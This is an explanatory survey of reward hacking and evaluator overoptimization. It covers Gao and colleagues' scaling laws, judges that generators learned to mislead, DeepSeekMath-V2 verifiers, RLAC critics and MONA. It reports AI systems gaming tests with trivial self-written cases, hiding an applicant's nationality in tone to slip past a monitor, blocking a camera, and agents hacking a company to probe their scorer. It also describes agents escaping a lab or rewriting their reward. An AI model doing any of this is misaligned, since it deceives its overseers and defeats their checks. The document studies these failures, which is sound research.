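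In this model, a mediocre evaluator is wasteful but never harmful, because quality keeps rising as it sees more samples. That depends on how its errors are distributed. The score has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality if it equals true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with three times the variance of quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that when quality is normally distributed and the errors are either normally distributed or confined to a very small range, higher scores always mean higher quality on average.

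The guarantee can fail when the errors have heavy tails, meaning that huge errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose quality is still normally distributed, but the probability density of an error of size z shrinks only as 1/z⁴. A score of 20 could come from an excellent answer (quality 3, error 17) or an average one (quality 0, error 20). A quality of 3 is about 90 times less likely than a quality of 0, but an error of 20 is only about 1.9 times less likely than an error of 17. The score is therefore about 47 times more likely to have come from the average answer. With a few samples, the highest-scoring answer is usually a good one, but with enough samples it is usually the one with the largest error, and the gain in quality shrinks back toward zero.

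Independent errors can eliminate the gain, but they can't make the chosen answers worse than average. That can happen only when the evaluator's largest errors favour bad answers.

Reddy M and Karmakar also ran an experiment in which the gain nearly disappeared. Each task was to find a short program that turned given inputs into given outputs, and true quality was the share of eight test cases the program passed. The learned evaluator's only inputs were the program's length and which operations and adjacent pairs of operations it contained. A random candidate passed 8% of the tests. Running 2,048 candidates and choosing the best raised this to 83%. With the learned evaluator's scores used to choose instead, quality peaked at around 512 candidates and had fallen to 10% by 2,048. In a larger version with about ten billion possible programs, quality levelled off rather than falling.

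Correlation was also a poor guide to an evaluator's usefulness. In the same preprint, language models judging real code had a correlation of only about 0.12 with test results, but when choosing among 32 samples they achieved 74% of what a perfect judge would have. They were good at ranking the best answers, which is almost all that selection depends on.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the best-known measurements of overoptimization, using models from the GPT-3 family. Collecting human judgments at every stage would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true quality of an answer. This "gold standard" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which the team used to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter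 generator against each proxy. The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy's score kept rising.

They measured how far the generator had moved by its KL divergence from the original. This is the average, over the new generator's answers, of log(probability now / probability before), using natural logarithms. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 100 gives about 3.6. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fit the gold score R, measured from the original generator's average:

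- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

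The model with normal errors predicts roughly the α term, since the highest of n normal scores grows approximately in proportion to d. It doesn't account for the β term, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and the generator will keep writing longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping.

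Larger proxies did better, but the improvement was gradual. The problem did not suddenly disappear at any size tested, even though the largest proxy had more than twice as many parameters as the generator. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, α barely changed and β shrank as the proxy grew. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

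A 6-billion-parameter generator started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training. But both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. If this held generally, a developer wouldn't need to enlarge the evaluator just because the generator had grown. But the team tested only two sizes and warned that its formulas might fail for generators that can deliberately manipulate an evaluator.

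*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, so doing without a separate reward model doesn't remove the problem.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a developer can safely optimize with a given amount of preference data. In their model, the average gain in quality can't exceed

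σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. So K should grow only about as fast as the logarithm of M. If it grows faster, the generator starts to exploit errors that the data were too few to correct. Even with p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data's ceiling only from about 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

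This ceiling applies to an evaluator of any size, but only because the theoretical model assumes that comparing some answers gives the evaluator no information about the others. Real evaluators generalise from one answer to another, and they start with knowledge from pretraining. The results still followed the predicted shape in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gain rose roughly in proportion to √(log M), plus a constant. The experiments only selected or reweighted existing answers, so they don't show that the same law holds when a generator is trained.

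### When the gold standard is fooled too

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-standard experiment with modern language models as judges. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, reasoned first. They then trained three generators of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

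The table compares each judge's agreement with the gold standard on a fixed test, where 100 is perfect, with what happened in training.

| Judge | Agreement on the fixed test | Did the gold score hold up in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Scores at once, 14 billion parameters | 87.8 | No |
| The same, with marking guidelines written by gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | No |
| Reasons first, 4 billion parameters | 85.9 | Yes |
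| Reasons first, 8 billion parameters | 89.3 | Yes |
| Reasons first, 8 billion parameters, but never saw gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 86.0 | No |

Agreement on the fixed test barely predicted the outcome. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge succeeded where a more accurate judge more than three times its size had failed. Among judges that scored without reasoning first, larger ones led to a higher peak and a later decline in gpt-oss-120b's scores, but every generator trained against them eventually scored high with its own judge and low with gpt-oss-120b. Longer reasoning also helped. A judge that wrote about 43 tokens before scoring was exploited much more than one that wrote about 200, and neither produced generators as strong as those trained against a judge that wrote nearly 1,000.

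The researchers read roughly 100 of the answers behind the best gold scores and found that the generator, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to consistently avoid the task and write text that misled judges about how good its answer was. The trick worked on gpt-oss-120b, even after the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to warn against it. It also worked on GPT-4.1 in a public benchmark with different requests and a different judging method. In that benchmark's creative writing tasks, the generator beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

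An 8-billion-parameter generator trained against a 4-billion-parameter judge learned to deceive a 120-billion-parameter judge it had never trained against. The other two generators didn't perform as well, so this doesn't happen every time. But it shows that experiments using a model as the gold standard can detect exploitation only when the proxy and the gold standard make different mistakes. Gao and colleagues had named correlation between reward models as a possible flaw in their experiment, and here the reasoning judges had learned to imitate the model that checked the results. If nobody had read the answers, the experiment would have looked like a success for reasoning judges.

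### Staying close to typical answers

Two participants in an online debate about AI risk disagreed over whether a developer could avoid these failures by using a larger evaluator and giving it more data. One, a sceptic, argued that writing a really good essay depends less on the ability to write typical essays than on the ability to tell robustly which essays are good. The sceptic thought that optimizing hard against a learned evaluator would produce strange outputs that the evaluator wrongly rates highly.

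The optimist replied with an example from image generation. If a program adjusts an image only to maximize a classifier's confidence that it shows a face, the result doesn't look like a face. But diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic images, can produce good faces using the same classifier. The classifier only has to distinguish faces from other things, because the diffusion model has already learned what real images look like. On this view, an evaluator can be imperfect as long as the generator stays close to what it learned from real examples.

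The sceptic agreed that this works for faces, but only because faces are typical of the images the model learned from. The sceptic predicted that a model trained on every kind of image except faces would struggle to produce good faces under a classifier's guidance. Similarly, a system that has to stay close to typical plans could not do anything very different from what people have done before. The optimist answered that the system could learn from its own outputs and gradually move on to new things, and that people can plan strange futures without much difficulty.

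Keeping a generator close to its original version allows modest improvements but rules out very large ones. The bound from Aouad and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the limit. If quality is normally distributed among the original generator's answers, a gain of g standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least g²/2. A gain of three standard deviations therefore requires a divergence of at least 4.5, which is well within the range of ordinary training. A gain of ten requires at least 50, whereas choosing the best of 60,000 samples produces a divergence of only about 10.

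Experiments give little reason to think that a penalty for moving away from typical outputs does more than limit the search. In Gao and colleagues' setup, penalizing KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though they warned that this might depend on their settings. A similar penalty didn't prevent the decline in the 2026 study of judges. The optimist's plan to let the system learn from its own outputs also has a drawback, because each round changes which outputs are typical without updating the evaluator's training data to match.

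The sceptic also doubted that replacing the learned evaluator with a perfect one would be enough, arguing that a system could fake success even in front of many ideal human judges. Safety then requires that faking success convincingly be at least as hard as doing the task. The optimist asked why a system would fake success at all, and proposed testing systems in sealed simulations to catch deception. The optimist also saw no reason for imperfect planning to lead to bad outcomes more often than good ones.

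A generator can learn to produce outputs that merely look successful without any deceptive intent, if its search finds some and training rewards them. Reddy M and Karmakar found that instructing a language model to write misleading answers didn't raise a judge's scores, but picking the highest-scoring of its honest answers created large gaps between score and quality. Similarly, even if an evaluator's errors fall equally often on good and bad plans, choosing the plan with the highest estimate favours plans it has overrated. If the errors are normally distributed, the chosen plan is still better than average. If they have heavy tails or mostly favour bad plans, it may not be.

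Some recent agents have gone further and tried to find out how their evaluator works. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, seemed to do so mainly to learn how their test's scorer worked.

### Updating the evaluator during training

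The main remedy is to keep training the evaluator on the generator's new answers. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their own formula. Suppose a developer divides a reinforcement learning run of total distance d into k equal rounds, and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

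Four rounds would give about 2.4 times the gain of a single round at the distance where the single round would peak. Gao and colleagues didn't test this formula, and it can't hold for arbitrarily large k because it implies unlimited gains as k grows. Updating the evaluator also doesn't remove the part of the error that α reflects, which comes from noise rather than unfamiliar answers.

Reddy M and Karmakar tested the idea on a small scale, using real reinforcement learning on programs. When the reward model stayed fixed, the scores it gave rose while true performance fell by 90%. When they retrained it during the run on true results for 10% of the outputs, final performance was six times as high as with the fixed model. Retraining on true results also worked better than updating the reward model with an LLM judge, which suggests that true labels made much of the difference.

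True labels are expensive when only an expert can supply them. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried to automate most of the labelling for mathematical proofs. They began with a generative verifier like those described earlier, which analyses a proof's faults before scoring it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has small errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. The team collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs for them, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs. They then trained the verifier with a reward of 1 − |its score − the expert's score|.

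The verifier could earn the full reward by correctly giving a bad proof 0 while inventing the fault it reported. To prevent this, mathematicians also scored the verifier's analyses, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those scores. The verifier's reward became its accuracy in scoring the proof multiplied by the meta-verifier's quality score for its analysis, so inventing a fault now lowered its reward. The average quality score rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in scoring proofs. But the meta-verifier produced those quality scores, so they are weaker evidence than scores from the mathematicians would be.

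Next, the team trained a generator to write proofs that the verifier would score highly. It had noticed that a generator asked to check its own proof tended to declare it correct even when the separate verifier easily found faults. So the generator had to follow each proof with an analysis of its own, and its reward, provided that it used the right format, was

0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the generator's own score × quality of its analysis).

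If the proof is worthless and the generator rates it as perfect, the reward is 0. If the generator reports the failure and explains it correctly, the reward is 0.24. A correct proof with a correct assessment gets 1, so the generator does best by fixing mistakes before it submits the proof.

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder for the verifier to find, and the team needed labels for the new proofs. They ran the verifier on each proof many times. Whenever an analysis reported a fault, they ran the meta-verifier on the report several times and counted the fault as real if a majority of those checks confirmed it. The lowest score became the proof's label if enough confirmed analyses gave that score. If no fault was confirmed, the team labelled the proof correct. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds this process completely replaced human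 labelling, and its labels agreed well with expert judgment in spot checks.

Repeated checking works well if the verifier has some chance of detecting each fault. If it detects a particular fault in 20% of its analyses, and the analyses are independent, the chance that 64 of them all miss it is 0.8^64, or less than one in a million. But analyses by the same model can be far from independent, as Pandit and colleagues' repeated quick checks showed. If the verifier can't detect the fault at all, 64 analyses are no better than one, and the process labels the bad proof as correct. The next verifier then learns from that wrong label.

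For each competition problem, the finished system wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians who marked the final proofs judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and when the system failed, it could usually identify what was wrong. It still had difficulty with the hardest Olympiad problems.

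By the end, one model was both writing and checking the proofs. This is good evidence that, at least in mathematics, an evaluator can keep up with a generator of the same size through several rounds of training. Proofs are a favourable case because they contain everything a judge needs and a real fault is usually easier to confirm than to find, and the method depends on both of these properties.

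### A critic that has to find a real fault

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the evaluator an opponent of the generator. An answer often has to meet many requirements, such as every fact in a biography being true or a program handling every possible input. Checking them all may be impractical or impossible. But an answer meets every requirement exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail, so the evaluator only has to find that one.

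For each answer, the critic names a single suspected fault, such as a false claim or an input that would break the program. An outside validator then checks it. If the fault is real, the critic wins and the generator loses. If it isn't, the generator wins. Both models learn from the results, so the critic has to look for new weaknesses as the generator fixes the old ones. In symbols, training looks for the generator that does best against the strongest critic:

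max over generators, min over critics, of the average of R(request, answer, suspected fault),

where R is 1 if the answer passes the validator's check and 0 if it fails.

The critic's method raised the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies written by an 8-billion-parameter model from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% but made 5.7 times as many calls to the validator. Training against a fixed reward model reached 72.3%. On programming tests the advantage was much smaller. One base model's average rose from 50.8 to 53.2 with the critic's method and to 52.3 with training on ordinary unit tests, though the critic's method used only 9% as many problems.

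Wu and colleagues also froze the critic to see whether it had to keep learning. In the programming experiment, the share of the frozen critic's proposed tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% within three rounds, as the generator learned what the critic tested for. The share stayed above 39% for a critic that kept learning. In the biography experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model, the generator trained with the frozen critic wrote about 18 correct facts per biography, down from nearly 20 before training, while the one trained with the learning critic wrote almost 22. The frozen critic's generator had a slightly higher percentage of correct facts, 82.5% compared with 81.7%, but it achieved this by writing less.

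The critic and the generator started from the same model in the biography experiments, so the critic had no advantage in size. The validator kept the critic accurate by comparing claims with Wikipedia. When the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the share of correct facts fell to 60.7%, slightly below the 61.9% the model had achieved without any training. A critic that keeps learning therefore cannot replace a source of truth. Researchers can check a date of birth against Wikipedia or run a program to see whether it crashes, but neither method can show whether an untried plan would work.

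## What does a judge need in order to check a plan?

Most steps in a plan are good or bad because of what follows from them. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* is an online dialogue about whether people could safely use plans written by a powerful AI system. One commenter imagines asking such a system how to beat a grandmaster at chess. The system advises the player to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went, which sounds like small talk. But the grandmaster had an affair in Madrid, takes the question as a threat to reveal it, and loses on purpose. To see what is wrong with this step, a judge would have to know about the affair, predict how the grandmaster would react, and object to winning by blackmail, and knowing chess wouldn't help with any of this.

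A judge must predict whether a plan will reach its goal, predict what else it will cause, and decide whether the goal is worth having. The Madrid plan would reach its goal, and the objection is to its other effects. In the story of King Midas, which opens the Stanford lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), the goal itself is bad. Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and the genie granted exactly that, so his food, water and daughter turned to gold too. A judge who checked only whether the genie's plan would fulfil the wish would have approved it.

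To predict whether a plan will succeed, a judge has to follow one chain of events to one result. Checking that the plan has no harmful side effects is more open-ended, like checking that a program has no security holes, because the judge can't list every possibility in advance. The judge also needs a standard of what matters to decide whether the goal is worth having, and better predictions can't provide that standard.

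In chess, the last two tasks almost disappear. Van Roy notes that a programmer can write down the whole goal by giving 1 to a won position, −1 to a lost one and 0 to every other, and that a program that can only move pieces can't blackmail anyone. The dialogue's main argument was that most workable plans for something like curing cancer involve acquiring resources in ways hostile to human values, so a person inspecting the plans would have to read many to find a good one, and might not recognise the bad ones. Commenters used chess to dispute this. One critic replied that the same argument, word for word, would apply to beating a grandmaster, where it clearly fails. Another commenter suggested that the danger grows with a task's difficulty and its entanglement with the real world. The critic agreed but asked why the danger should start at one level of difficulty rather than at half or ten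 times that level, a question nobody could answer.

### The value of a step

Reinforcement learning has a standard way to score a step by what follows from it. Let V(s) be the total future reward an agent can expect from a situation s, and Q(s, a) the total it can expect if it first takes action a. Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025), in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, give the usual relation between the two:

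Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

An action is worth its immediate reward plus the average value of the situations it may lead to. Here s′ is the next situation, E means the average over possible next situations, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and an agent has two options. The first gives a reward of 5 and leads to a situation worth 10, for a total value of 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. The second gives a reward of −2, then an 80% chance of a situation worth 30 and a 20% chance of one worth nothing, for an expected value of −2 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 30) = 19.6. The second option is better, but a judge that looked only at the immediate reward would reject it.

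This formula includes all three tasks of a plan judge, which are predicting whether the plan will succeed, predicting its side effects, and judging whether the results are worth having. The average over future situations depends on both predictions, and r has to contain the standard for what is worth having. If r gives no weight to some kind of harm, a judge can predict that harm perfectly and still approve the plan.

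V also depends on what the agent will do next. Giving up a queen is a blunder unless the player has seen the follow-up. So to judge a single step, a judge may have to predict the agent's later steps as well as how the world will respond.

A value function learns from experience. It estimates Q before each step, then compares that estimate with the reward received plus its estimate for the new situation, and adjusts to reduce the difference. Its estimates are therefore most reliable in situations like those the agent has already been through.

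### The critic inside a planner

Some writers on AI alignment argue that any system able to solve new problems must already contain a judge of plans. Habits are enough for familiar work, but someone facing a new problem has to think of a plan, imagine how it would turn out, decide whether that would be good, and try another plan if not. Some AI systems divide these jobs among an actor that proposes plans, a model that predicts their outcomes, and a critic (a value function) that scores them. The board-game programs from AlphaGo to MuZero work roughly this way. Language models also propose ideas, evaluate them and drop some when they reason step by step, though they have no separately trained critic.

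If the argument is right, good judges of plans are possible, since every good planner has one. But Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI systems modelled on the brain might behave, describes a problem with these judges in *Reward Function Design*. A brain-like planner uses its learned critic to choose among plans, because the true reward arrives only after it has acted. Training makes the critic approximate the true reward on the kinds of plan the agent has tried, but the two will differ on unfamiliar plans, which an inventive planner will produce. The reward corrects the critic only after the agent has carried out a plan, which is too late if the plan was for the agent to copy itself out of the laboratory or rewrite its own reward function.

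Byrnes illustrates the difference between critic and reward with addictive drugs. In his account, the brain's reward system would rate taking the drug as good, but many people's learned judgement rates it as bad, so they never try it. Some addicts take medicine that blocks the drug's effect, in effect editing their own reward to match their judgement. We approve of this because we side with the person, but if an AI agent did the same, the programmer who wrote its reward function would have an agent that no longer pursued it.

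The argument is about a type of system that nobody has built yet, as Byrnes acknowledges, and it is unclear how far it applies to language models. But it suggests a useful division of labour, in which the model predicts outcomes and a separate critic only scores them. An outside judge could be just as simple if it could rely on the planner's predictions. The claim that a judge must reason about consequences as well as the planner does applies only to judges that can't rely on those predictions and have to make their own.

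### Large critics and small actors

Experiments with simulated robots give some evidence about how much capacity the critic, which judges actions, needs compared with the actor, which chooses them. Developers usually make the two networks the same size. *Honey, I Shrunk The Actor* (2021) reports that this wastes parameters. The researchers cut the number of weights in the actor by 77% on average, and by 97% in the best case, without a significant loss of performance. They had expected this because they thought the critic does most of the modelling of how the environment behaves. If they are right, judging actions by their consequences takes more capacity than choosing them, at least once the actor has a good critic to learn from.

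Mastikhina and colleagues tried the same thing more widely and found that it usually hurt performance. When they kept the critics at full size and cut the actor to about 32%, 5% and 1% of its original weights, performance fell in all the environments tested. The critics also got worse as the actor shrank, with their errors on fresh data growing relative to their errors on the data they had learned from.

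The team traced much of the damage to the data that small actors collect. A full-size actor that learned from a smaller actor's data did worse the smaller that actor was. The smallest actor generally improved when it learned from a full-size actor's data, at least in the environments where shrinking had hurt most. Small actors tried a narrower range of actions, and their critics underestimated how good the available actions were. The learning method makes such underestimates more likely because it trains two critics and always uses the lower of their two estimates. Using the average or the higher estimate instead recovered much of the lost performance, and in one task a small actor trained this way did better than a full-size actor trained with the lower estimate.

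The two papers therefore agree more than they seem to. A small actor can be enough, but only if its critic is accurate, and the critic's accuracy depends on how widely the actor explores. Neither result shows how large a critic has to be, because the experiments shrank the actors, not the critics. The networks were also tiny (the 2025 critics had two layers of 256 units) and received the true reward from a simulator at every step, whereas a judge of real plans rarely has comparable feedback.

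### Ruling before or after the outcome

A judge that waits to see a plan's outcome can avoid much of the work of predicting it. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled top players and looked like a mistake. After the game they understood that it was brilliant. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses this move, known as Move 37, to show what a human judge can miss. A judge who had to approve each move beforehand would probably have rejected it, while training based only on who won could reward it.

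Judging a strategy by its result works in Go because the result of a game is beyond dispute. In most other settings, the judge sees only part of the outcome, and the agent may have influenced which part. A strange strategy that scores well may be a discovery, or it may have led to a situation where the scoring no longer works. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can't be relied on to tell which. Waiting for the result also doesn't protect against a plan whose harm is irreversible.

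A judge that must evaluate a plan before it is carried out needs a way to predict what the plan would do. For puzzles in a formal planning language, each action lists what it requires and what it changes, so a short program can step through the plan and confirm that it reaches the goal. Language models cannot check plans with the same certainty, even for these puzzles. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) was an early study of their limits in checking their own answers to reasoning and planning problems.

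Outside such puzzles, somebody has to supply the rules. In *Reframing inner alignment*, davidad (2022) argued that proving an AI system will perform well requires a precisely defined model of the world. The proof could then cover every situation the model allows, including ones that never came up in training. He thought small errors in the model would do limited harm, so that a 1% difference between the model and reality should lead to about a 1% chance of failure, though he wasn't sure of the exact theorem.

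The measure he had in mind is the largest difference, across all events, between the model's probability and the true one. If the model gives a plan no chance of causing a disaster, the real chance is at most 1%, provided that the bound holds for the plan the system actually chooses. A model can be accurate about ordinary plans and badly wrong about a few strange ones, and a search for the highest score tends to find the strange ones, as it does with any learned evaluator. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, made a similar objection in the comments. He thought it extremely probable that some systems could do harm and still be scored as safe. davidad replied that this would be a fault in the scorer, which is true, but someone still has to build a scorer without that fault.

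### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Even a judge that correctly identifies which steps are useful can do great damage if it rewards them in the wrong way. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with an example that has only three situations. Van Roy's lecture notes also cover the example.

The agent spends most of its time in a *common state*, where it gets no reward. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching the *instrumental goal*, where it gets a reward of −1 per step. This state is useful only because it leads to the *terminal goal*. From the instrumental goal, the agent can stay or move on to the terminal goal, where it gets a large reward M and returns to the common state.

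If ε is 1/100 and M is 100, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. No policy earns more per step. The worst policy is to reach the instrumental goal and stay there forever, which earns −1 per step.

Suppose that an evaluator scores everything correctly except the instrumental goal, to which it gives M/20, or 5, because getting there is progress. Under these scores, full rounds earn 105 every 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. The policy with the best score therefore stays there and never reaches the terminal goal, so its true reward is the worst possible. With these numbers, even a reward of 1 for the instrumental goal, a hundredth of the reward for the terminal goal, would lead to the same policy.

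The evaluator isn't wrong that the instrumental goal is a good place to be. With a payoff of 100 one step away, being there is worth about 97 more than being in the common state. It has confused value, which includes what is still to come, with reward, which doesn't. Marklund and colleagues measure the confusion by a number β between 0 and 1:

evaluator's score = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

The score may also be stretched or shifted, which doesn't change which policy is best. In the example above, a β of 3% is enough to produce the worst policy. The paper proves that any fixed amount of confusion, however slight, has the same effect if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

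Reward models trained on human comparisons are likely to make this mistake. The usual method, which Christiano and colleagues used for the simulated robot's backflip, assumes that people prefer the clip that contains more reward. But people comparing two short clips often prefer the one that ends in a more promising position. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way between single steps from the same starting point, a reward model with enough data learns the value function, give or take a constant. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

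In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. It kept receiving reward there, while finishing the level would have ended the game and the reward. An older experiment produced similar behaviour with a hand-written reward. An agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for getting closer to its destination, and it learned to circle the destination at varying distances without ever arriving.

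According to the paper, the danger arises where the agent can't reach rewarding situations often but can easily return to or remain in a situation that is valuable but unrewarding. The paper predicts that many real tasks will be like this, but proves it only for the three-state example. One hypothetical case is an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder, trained on experts' choices between transcripts. Holding off a compulsion for a minute is an early step in treatment. If the therapist gets reward for each such minute and nothing more once the patient is cured, it gets the most reward by repeating that exercise forever. The company selling it would notice and fix this, but the next version might get stuck on another step.

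There are ways to avoid the confusion. Van Roy describes a different model of how people choose, in which each clip's total is the reward it contains plus the value of its final situation:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(reward in A + V(end of A) − reward in B − V(end of B))

The system learns r and V separately from the same comparisons and can then train the agent on r alone.

Another way is to score an action by comparing it with the best action available, using Q(s, a) − V(s), where V assumes the best policy. In the three-state example, staying at the instrumental goal scores about −2 and moving on scores 0, so the trap disappears. This works if the scores are exact. Marklund and colleagues cite experiments in which agents did poorly when a learned reward only approximated the scores.

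### Moving the foresight to an overseer

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose to change how the agent uses the judge's scores. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose actions for their immediate reward plus all the reward expected later. It can therefore learn a first step whose only purpose is to make a later step score well. When an agent gets a high score for behaviour its designers wouldn't want, and at least two steps were needed to do it, the paper calls this multi-step reward hacking. MONA trains the agent to consider only the score of its next action:

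score(s, a) = r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

The immediate reward is r_I. The approval, r_A, is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, made without seeing what the action leads to. In the earlier formula, this estimate replaces γ · E[V(s′)], which the agent would otherwise learn from experience. The agent can still carry out long plans, but each step is there because the overseer expected it to help.

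This also makes the mistake in the three-state example harmless. Suppose the overseer gives the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal roughly their true values of 0, 97 and 99. An agent that adds up scores over a long run will stay at the instrumental goal and collect 97 at every step. An agent that compares only the two states it could enter next will move on to the terminal goal, because 99 is more than 97. A judge that scores value is therefore right for training an agent that looks one step ahead, but dangerous for training one that looks further.

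The team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both the same rewards:

- **Writing tests and code.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model read a programming problem, wrote test cases for it, and then wrote code. It earned reward for valid and correct tests, and then for code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. MONA's measured reward was lower, but its code did better on high-quality tests that the model hadn't seen.
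- **Reviewing loans.** A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, the right decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality every time. The ordinary agent learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It described the finances of a Welsh applicant favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with more doubt, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. The MONA agent scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference to its decisions.
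- **Blocking a camera.** An agent on a small grid was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole, where a camera would see it and end the task. Agents that looked far enough ahead pushed a box in front of the camera and then scored with both boxes. The MONA agent didn't.

The overseer did not have to recognise the trick in any of these cases. The score for passing the tests had no influence on how the model learned to write them. However, the settings were small, with only two steps in each language task, and the team had to instruct the first model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

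MONA's protection disappeared when approval depended on real outcomes. In the loan task, the team replaced the overseer's opinion with a trial in which a frozen copy of the decision-maker read each rewritten application, and the result of its decision became the approval. The agent soon learned to convey the applicant's nationality to the frozen copy through its tone, and the copy used it. Approval has to depend on whether a step looks like a good idea, so MONA can only use a judge that evaluates the step before its outcome is known.

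So MONA requires a lot from its overseer. In the safest version, the overseer approves a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves, which limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be better for the overseer to estimate how useful the step will be to the agent. That takes less skill than making the plan, but the overseer still has to understand why the step would help. The camera experiment suggests that these estimates can be rough. With noisy approval, the one-step agent did the task less consistently, but letting it look somewhat further ahead restored good performance without the agent using the camera trick.

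An overseer who lacks the foresight could get it elsewhere, for instance from a prediction market, where traders bet on how well each step will turn out. But an accurate forecast of the score doesn't help if the score is wrong. Traders in the loan task might spot the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and so lead the overseer to approve the trick unknowingly. They would have predicted whether the plan reaches its goal, but the overseer also needed to know how the plan would reach it.

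The overseer must also be able to judge each step, because MONA does not prevent tricks that the agent can complete within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still have written code that recognised its own test cases and printed the expected answers. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough to evaluate, and a more capable agent can do more harm in one step.

MONA also limits performance. An agent trained this way would probably never learn Move 37, because no human overseer would have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose mistakes developers can usually still find and correct. The method allows a judge to supervise a planner that could foresee more than the judge does, but only by limiting the planner to plans the judge understands.

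### Tests on long records of agents at work

The best direct measurements of plan judges come from records of what agents did, known as trajectories. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a test built from 1,171 pairs of trajectories. Each trajectory contains a user's requests, the agent's messages, its calls to outside tools such as search or booking services, and the tools' outputs. The judge must pick the better of two attempts at the same task. Some pairs test planning, and others test whether the agent recovered from errors, refused harmful requests, or noticed that its tools were useless for the task.

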